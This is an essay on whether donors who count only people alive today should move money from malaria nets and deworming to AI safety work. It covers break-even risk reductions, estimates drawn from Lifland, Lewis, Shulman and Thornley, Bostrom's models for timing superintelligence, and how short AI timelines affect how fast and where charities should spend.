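If AI killed everyone within a few decades, the victims would include children who sleep under bed nets now. Critics say that moving money to AI safety lets people die today for the sake of future people. Supporters can reply that they are protecting the same people as the malaria charities, from a different danger. Whether this justifies moving money depends on how much a donation reduces that danger.

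### Where the argument came from

A widely discussed version comes from Scott Alexander, the blogger who answered Matthews in 2015. In *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, Alexander (2022) told readers under about 50 that AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and thought supporters should start with that when talking to non-philosophers. Six months earlier, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to the notes to *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), US agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen, and at that rate the death of all Americans would be a $1.3 quadrillion loss.

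Neither was the first to make this argument. *Existential risk as common cause* calls it "an old argument", though its author couldn't find the source. A paper from 2000 on the dangers of particle colliders, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated the toll in immediate deaths before considering anyone unborn. The legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in 2004. But Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, knew of nobody who had calculated what the argument implied in dollars.

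### The break-even

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion of health giving saves at most 200,000 people. It would probably save fewer, because such a large sum would have to pay for some more expensive programmes. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so $1 billion of AI work saves as many people in expectation if it cuts the chance of extinction by

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.0024 percentage points

That is about 1 in 41,000. If the risk is 5%, the AI work has to remove about 0.05% of it. If the risk is 0.1%, it has to remove 2.4%.

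Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse here. Cutting a 5% risk "by 1%" could mean reducing it to 4.95% or to 4%, and the second cut is twenty times as large.

Counting lives rather than years of life favours AI work, because health programmes mostly save small children, who have more years left than the average person. Suppose each child saved lives another 60 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts the average remaining life of everyone alive at about 40 years. The health money then buys 12 million years of life, and extinction tomorrow would destroy 328 billion. The break-even rises to 0.0037 percentage points.

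It rises again if the disaster comes later. In twenty years, many people alive today will have died and the rest will be older, so they will have only about half of those 328 billion years left to lose. The disaster would also kill people born in the meantime, but a donor who counts only people alive today would not count them.

| Assumptions | Break-even cut in risk | Share of a 5% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk |
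|---|---|---|---|
| Count lives, at $5,000 each | 0.0024 points | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Count lives, at $9,400 each | 0.0013 points | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| Count years, disaster now | 0.0037 points | 0.07% | 3.7% |
| Count years, disaster in 20 years | 0.0073 points | 0.15% | 7.3% |
| As above, but half of people survive and health giving saves a life for $3,000 | 0.024 points | 0.5% | 24% |

The last row combines several assumptions that favour health giving. One of them, that half of people would survive, is a guess, but Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. The break-even is still only ten times as high as in the first row. If the risk is 5%, AI work would need to remove only one part in 200 of it.

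### What $1 billion might achieve

Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, found it suspicious that AI should come first whether or not future people matter, so he tested the argument in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He started with a 10% risk from AI this century and an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce that risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would last 30 years, so a total of $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That works out to $375 per life saved, compared with $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. Because the numbers were so rough, he thought the two were approximately equal despite this gap.

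Lewis was less optimistic. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly across the years, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of one year's risk. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. If global health giving saves 60 years of life for $5,000, it costs about $83 per year, making it about 110 times more cost-effective.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley considered a US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a disaster killing at least five billion people this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they thought 0.5 percentage points was a better estimate.

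Converting these figures to the effect of $1 billion, and adding the cautious assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill used for strong longtermism, gives:

| Source of the assumptions | Cut in risk per $1 billion | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 0.0001 points | 8,200 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.00025 points | 12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, better estimate | 0.00125 points | 62,500 |
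| Greaves and MacAskill, cautious | 0.001 points | 82,000 |
| Health giving | – | 200,000 |
| Lifland | 0.033 points | 2.7 million |

The two rows for Shulman and Thornley count five billion deaths, and the other AI rows count 8.2 billion.

If we count only people alive today, Lifland's assumptions are the only ones that favor AI. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, AI work was thousands of times more effective when they counted future people, but giving to global health is more than twice as effective for people alive today. However, they meant their 0.1% risk as a minimum. With a 5% risk and everything else the same, $1 billion of AI work would save about four million people.

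Lewis, Lifland, and Greaves and MacAskill all assume that $1 billion or $3 billion removes 1% of the risk. That round number is based on judgment, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. They reach different answers mainly because they start with different risks. Shulman and Thornley's average is a poor guide to AI grants, because most of their $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI.

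Their programme still easily passes the US government's own test. The Department of Transportation values an American life at $11.8 million, over 2,000 times what GiveWell pays to save one. The cautious version of the programme costs $80,000 per life saved, counting everyone in the world. That is far below the government's figure but 16 times as expensive as health giving. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also values American lives at about $10 million, and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones points out that the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a 0.3% risk of death from Covid. These are good arguments for governments to spend more, but they don't show that a donor should move money from bed nets to AI, because the donor can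 save lives far more cheaply than the US government usually does.

The next $1 billion may also achieve much less than the first. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that later donations would be 10 to 100 times less effective. Dividing Lifland's figure of 2.7 million lives by 10 leaves AI slightly ahead of health giving, and dividing it by 100 leaves AI far behind.

People involved in Coefficient Giving's AI grants disagreed about Lifland's result. Lifland quotes Dustin Moskovitz, who thought that being "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people was hardly a decisive point against work on existential risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at the same funder, agreed, provided Lifland's estimates were right, but thought the available grants would reduce AI risk substantially less than Lifland estimated. Alexander Berger had similar doubts. Scott Alexander, the best-known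 advocate of the argument from living people, didn't rely on it alone. He replied that his own longtermism rested on a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

Lifland's post also shows how a funding bar can be mistaken for evidence of what grants achieve. It lists general work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life. Another commenter traced these figures to a proposal about what funders *should* pay to cut the risk by 0.01 points, which doesn't show that any grant achieves that cut at that price.

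### Tiny changes, guessed risks and possible harm

Nobody could detect a fall of 0.0024 percentage points in the risk of extinction. To make such numbers easier to think about, Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and asking in how many of them the programme would prevent a catastrophe. For $1 billion of AI work to match health giving, it would have to do so in at least one in 41,000 of those worlds. This clarifies the claim but isn't evidence that it's true.

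A change can be real even if it's too small to measure. As Lifland points out, a single day's work by an average safety researcher must have some effect on the risk. It's easier to judge whether a larger programme, costing $20 billion over decades, would remove 1% of a 5% risk. The break-even is almost exactly the same, and someone who knows the field can at least give reasons for an answer.

The estimates of the risk are opinions, and Shulman and Thornley call the ones for AI "the most speculative" of those they use. But the break-even calculation doesn't require a precise figure. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, so $1 billion would have to remove about 0.6% of the risk to match health giving. With the specialists' estimate of 3%, it would have to remove 0.08%. If the risk is below 0.0024%, even removing all of it would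 save fewer people than health giving. Holden Karnofsky similarly says in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that AI would be worth focusing on even with modest estimates of how many people it affects, because the risks are "really, really big" and neglected. He is less convinced about working on very small risks.

The objection that AI work could do harm is harder to answer. Suppose $1 billion of AI work will either lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. To match health giving, the work would need a 62% chance of lowering the risk, or 54% if the effect is 0.033 percentage points, Lifland's larger figure. Lifland wasn't sure that past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

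### Certain rescue against a little safety for everyone

At the break-even, $1 billion of AI work has a 99.998% chance of saving nobody, while the same money spent on nets will almost certainly save a great many children. The two are equal only on average, and a donor may think that people who would certainly die without help have a stronger claim to help than billions of people who would each become slightly safer.

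*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider, replies to part of this. Posner had valued a life less when the risk to it was very small. The article argues that a life is worth the same however small the risk. That is a good reason to count every life equally when adding up expected deaths, but it doesn't show that donors must base their choice on that total.

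Contractualists, who compare individual claims, can still prefer nets. In Ituri, a net lowers a child's chance of dying by about 1 in 120, about 340 times the reduction that AI work at the break-even gives any one person. But small risks to many people can also create duties. Someone who leaves broken glass on a busy path adds almost nothing to any one walker's risk, but should still pick it up. This example applies more directly to AI companies than to donors, because the donors didn't create the risk.

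Nets aren't quite a certain rescue either, because nobody can say which children they will save. Donors may still prefer nets because they are almost sure to save someone, and can put a number on that preference. If they count a nearly certain rescue as ten times as important as the same expected number of lives from AI work, the break-even rises to 0.024 percentage points, or 0.5% of a 5% risk. Lifland's assumptions still put AI work above that threshold, but only just, so a somewhat stronger preference for certainty would favor nets.

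### If slowing AI costs lives

Powerful AI might also save people by speeding up medical progress. If only people alive today count, a delay could cause more deaths than it prevents.

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by one day would lead to almost as many deaths as $1 billion of health giving prevents. The actual number would be lower, because new treatments take time to test and distribute and AI might not cure everything. But an AI programme that causes even a short delay could lose much of its advantage.

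In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. At today's death rate, the first delay would save 820 million people in expectation and result in up to 62 million deaths that AI medicine could have prevented. The second would save 82 million people and result in up to 620 million such deaths, though Barnett says nearly a billion. But if AI medicine would prevent only a tenth of the deaths during that decade, the second delay would save more lives than it lost.

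Barnett favours faster AI partly because he thinks that extinction risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. A commenter called titotal replied that people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast, so the same argument could support a slower pace.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, because it cures ageing. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

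(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a very different answer. In its main scenario, where AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Much of the case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on AI making people live far longer, not just making them richer.

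Society can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *n* the rate with it. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40 and *n* at 1/1,400, and the formula then gives a best delay of about eight months. But an *m* of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, and the actual figure is about 0.76%. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years, which exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With 0.76%, the formula gives about eleven years. The best delay is probably a little shorter, because the death rate among people alive today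 will rise as they age.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for months or a few years to test it before using it widely. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent.

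Replying to Alexander in 2022, William MacAskill warned that people who cared only about the present generation might decide that the benefits of AI outweighed a small risk, and become accelerationists. This argument matters most for donors who fund campaigns to pause AI, because they have to count the patients who might die as a result of the delay. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it doesn't raise this problem.

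## Asking whether short timelines weaken the case for global health

A donor can accept that transformative AI may be only a few years away and still keep buying bed nets, because a malaria campaign this year prevents deaths this year. Others who expect AI soon think it makes most other work pointless, so they would leave global health even if they had doubts about AI safety grants.

### Whether AI makes other work useless

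People who call work outside AI pointless usually give one of three reasons. If AI turns out well, it will cure malaria and end poverty without any help from donors. If it turns out badly, everyone will die, including the children saved by bed nets. And if nobody can tell what will happen, donors should keep their money until the world is more stable.

Defenders of global health on the Effective Altruism Forum have replied to all of these. An AI that cures malaria in 2031 does nothing for a child who dies in 2027. A cure also has to reach people. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but they don't help patients who lost their treatment when the US cut aid. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, health work still matters in the other 90% of cases. And donors who wait may find that the experienced staff have left by the time they want to start again.

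The same reasoning would count against AI safety. If AI will solve every problem, perhaps it will make itself safe too, and if the future is too uncertain to justify health programmes, it is too uncertain to justify many AI grants.

The defenders also point to nuclear weapons. In 1951, Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, unless something unforeseeable happened. Donors who had given up on ordinary health work because of this forecast would have missed the chance to help eradicate smallpox. This is only one case, though, and nobody could cite it if a nuclear war had killed everyone.

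These are good reasons to think health work will stay useful. But someone who favours AI safety can agree with all of them and still say AI safety does more good per dollar, a comparison the defenders deliberately left out.

### What a saved life is worth if AI is near

Suppose a net saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, AI arrives in five years, and there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone. Ignoring other dangers, the child gets the first five years for certain and has an 80% chance of the other 55:

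5 + 0.8 × 55 = 49 years

The expected gain falls by 11 years, or 18%. This reduces cost-effectiveness as much as raising the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to about $6,100 would.

The expected gain depends much less on when AI arrives than on the chance of disaster. If AI took 15 years to arrive, the expected gain would be 51 years. If it still took five years but the chance of disaster were 50%, the gain would be 32.5 years. The forum user aaboyles, who used to favour bed nets, came to expect a catastrophe within years and pointed out that most of the benefit of nets would come after that. For someone certain of disaster in five years, the gain falls by 92%. aaboyles still did not switch to AI grants, doubting that they would succeed or that the field needed small donations.

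A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) noted that AI could also make a saved life more valuable. If AI doesn't kill the child but adds 14 years to their life, the expected gain is back to about 60 years.

The same 20% risk greatly strengthens the case for AI safety. In five years, the people alive today will have roughly 290 billion years of life left in total. On the usual guess that $1 billion of AI work removes 1% of the risk, it saves 580 million of those years in expectation. The same money spent on health saves 12 million years if AI is harmless, or 9.8 million with the 20% risk. AI work is therefore 48 times as effective as health giving if we ignore how the risk reduces the value of health giving, and 59 times as effective if we include it. But if the $1 billion removes less than about 1/6,000 of the risk, health giving is still better.

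A donor therefore can't defend nets just by showing that AI won't make them useless. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), who funds work on alternatives to meat, advised grantmakers outside AI to plan for a substantial chance of transformative AI within five years. The advice didn't assume that they would change fields. A reader called Dicentra found it "very weird and confusing" to accept such short timelines and not reconsider the field. Conrad agreed that people should reconsider, but argued that grantmakers have an advantage in the field they know, and that AI non-profits have better candidates for AI grantmaking. That is a good reason for staff to stay in their field, but it doesn't apply to money, which a donor can give to someone else to spend.

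### Programmes that pay off later

Bed nets and seasonal malaria medicine prevent deaths within a season or two. Deworming, which means giving children pills against parasitic worms, is slower. GiveWell expects most of its benefits to come when the treated children grow up and earn more.

Suppose the extra income from deworming would start in 15 years and AI arrives in five. There is still a 20% chance that AI kills the child first. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that AI makes everyone so rich that the extra income hardly matters. That leaves a 30% chance that the child still needs the money, so deworming loses about 70% of its value, compared with 18% for the net.

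Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, distinguishes "fast" programmes such as pain relief, whose benefits end soon after the spending, from "slow" ones such as education, whose benefits continue for years. In Cook's model, moving the date by which AI is 50% likely from 2040 to 2030 shifts money towards fast programmes. Cook warns that the model is only an illustration and is sensitive to its inputs.

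By Cook's definition, saving a child's life is slow, because most of the years gained lie far ahead. But those years keep their value in a rich world, whereas extra income may not. It therefore helps to ask whether a programme will do its work before AI arrives, and whether people will still need the benefit afterwards. Bed nets do well on both questions.

Charity evaluators can allow for AI by raising the rate at which they discount future benefits. In 2022, GiveWell's rate was 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some major change would upset its forecasts. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that the rate was too low. Raising it to 5% would make deworming 19% less cost-effective, and raising it to 7% would make deworming about 45% less so. Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, tentatively suggested 4.8%, which would make deworming about 15% less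 cost-effective. GiveWell applies the rate to future earnings, not to the deaths it prevents now, and it did not expect even a 10% rate to change its list of top charities.

The proposal for 7% started from a forecast that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years. If the chance is the same every year, that works out at 3.8% a year. Many forecasts are now much shorter, and the same method gives:

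| AI has a 50% chance of arriving within | Chance each year | Chance it hasn't arrived after 2 years, when a net is wearing out | Chance it hasn't arrived after 15 years, when the extra income starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 76% | 13% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 87% | 35% |
| 18 years | 3.8% | 93% | 56% |
| 37 years | 1.9% | 96% | 76% |

The last column is too pessimistic about deworming, because AI could arrive years before it makes any difference to the poorest countries. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026), a call for projects on how AI could affect global health, says that ending poverty quickly could become technically possible, but that nothing guarantees poor people a share of the gains. AI might even make some poor countries poorer by taking over the outsourced office work they rely on for growth. Extra income would then matter more to people there than it does now, but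 deworming or schooling would be more valuable only if it still helped them earn that income.

Short timelines also weaken the case for some long research projects more than others. A ten-year search for a new malaria drug may be wasted if AI can design one in months. But clinical trials may stay slow, so Mousa counts trial sites in poor countries, which take years to build, among the investments that would matter in that case.

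### Spending sooner is not spending less

In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations and called progress in AI "a secondary factor" in its decision to spend faster. It expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world rich enough to need less health aid. The sooner and more likely such AI seems, the faster the funder wants to spend "a fixed pot" of health money. Its announcement says that two of its leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, "do not have the same timelines", but not whose are shorter. They can both support faster spending without agreeing on a date, because any substantial chance of such AI is a reason for it.

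Suppose a funder has $1 billion for health and plans to spend $100 million a year for ten years. If AI ends the need for aid after five years, half the money will come too late. Spending $200 million a year for five years avoids this without reducing the total. But a funder that cut its health budget to $600 million and spent it in three years would also be spending $200 million a year. The yearly figures don't show which of these is happening, so a critic has to ask how much the funder plans to spend in total.

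Spending faster also means funding less effective grants. Coefficient Giving has halved its bar, so the weakest grants it now makes do about half as much good per dollar as the weakest it made before. If the bar would otherwise have stayed the same, and we ignore investment returns, spending money sooner on these grants makes sense only if there is more than a 50% chance that the later grants would have been useless. Short timelines alone would rarely justify spending sooner. The new donors Coefficient Giving expects are a better reason to do so, because their money would lower the bar anyway.

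Individual donors face the same choice. ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, wrote about it in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025). ScienceMon reasoned that if superintelligence goes horribly, there will be nobody to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help, so either outcome is a reason to give to global health now. A commenter, CalebMaresca, described a third possibility, in which AI takes most people's jobs and makes owners of capital richer. Billions of people might then need help, and a donor who had saved would have more to give them.

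Short timelines can also make people hurry to fund work on AI. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), a couple explain that they drew on their savings to give away 81% in 2025 because they think this is a critical time to prevent powerful AI from being disastrous. Like ScienceMon, they want to give before it is too late, so a donor can't choose between causes on urgency alone.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, modeled a donor who wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes money useless, but doesn't know when that will be. Giving early lets the benefits compound, and keeping some money back guards against running out if that happens late.

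### Whether a donor has more influence if AI is near

People often argue that AI safety work matters most if AI is coming soon, because few people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare three cases, in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask which case would let a person do the most good, setting aside how likely each one is.

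The value of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much it reduces the risk and how good the future would be if it succeeded. MacAskill and Taylor think a small group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives by 2027, because institutions would have little time to respond. If it arrives in 2045, authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence over it. Overall, they estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be worth about 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. A grant that would cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

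They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that, but are less convinced that donors can. If AI is less than two years away, much of the money would be hard to use well. They advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035.

The numbers behind this are guesses. In the 2027 case, for example, MacAskill gave a 16% chance that people with good enough values end up in power, and Taylor gave 57%. They call their work a rough research note and admit that estimates made on a different day could have reversed the result.

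*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. Ord therefore wants people who work on AI to plan for both early and late dates. Ord estimates that a book that takes five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of the value it would have without AI, because transformative AI has only a one in five chance of arriving first.

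One commenter replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because the problem is more neglected now, the danger is greater if AI comes soon, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The commenter added that preparing for AI to come early tends to stay useful if it comes late, while preparing for it to come late is less useful if it comes early. The commenter saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research within five years.

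This disagreement matters less to donors than it seems, because the commenter was mainly giving advice about where people should work. MacAskill and Taylor also think that people who can start now may have the most influence if AI is near. A short timeline is therefore a stronger reason for an AI researcher to change projects than for a donor to move money quickly out of global health.

AI donors still have reason to give before 2035, because organisations take years to build. MacAskill has separately suggested that donors save money to pay for AI workers that can replace people. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objects that people may already have lost their influence by the time such workers exist, and that grants made now create more opportunities for the next few years.

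### What each side would regret if AI came late

Suppose transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050. Donors who acted on short timelines would have lost different things, and could recover only some of them:

| What the donor did | What was lost | Whether anyone can make it good |
|---|---|---|
| Moved money from nets to AI safety | Children who died of malaria | No, because later nets save other children |
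| Spent the health budget early | Money for later years | Partly, if new donors appear |
| Stopped deworming or schooling programmes | Benefits to children who have since grown up | Only for younger children |
| Closed a long research project | Years of progress and experienced staff | Partly, but slowly |
| Paid for AI safety work suited only to today's models | Most of the value of that work | Partly, if the people it trained are still useful |

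A donor who kept funding nets would have much less to regret. They might wish they had helped build the AI safety field earlier, but they would still have time to fund it. Early supporters of AI safety could also have lost credibility. Ord warns that if many years pass without dramatic change, people may dismiss the idea of AI risk, even if the danger is still ahead.

Coefficient Giving's early spending would look worst if AI came late and the new donors never appeared. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would rather act on today's information and "course-correct later" than let uncertainty stop it. Correcting course is easier for the funder than for a health programme that has expanded and then has to dismiss staff, although the children the programme had saved in the meantime would still be alive.

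If AI came early and caused a disaster, a donor who had kept funding bed nets might regret that choice more than one who had moved money to AI. Extinction and a child's death from malaria are both irreversible, so a donor can't settle the question by avoiding irreversible outcomes.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, describes it as a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Someone who wanted only to avoid the worst possible regret would give everything to AI safety, however unlikely the disaster or weak the grants. The interview also describes it as a mistake to treat uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual, which a health donor could easily do.

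Thinking about regret is more useful for deciding *how* to move money. A donor can reduce health funding slowly enough for charities to keep their experienced staff and find other funders. The donor can also favour AI grants that train people or build methods likely to outlast today's models. Both precautions make it easier to change course if AI arrives later than expected, though neither helps the children who go without nets in the meantime.
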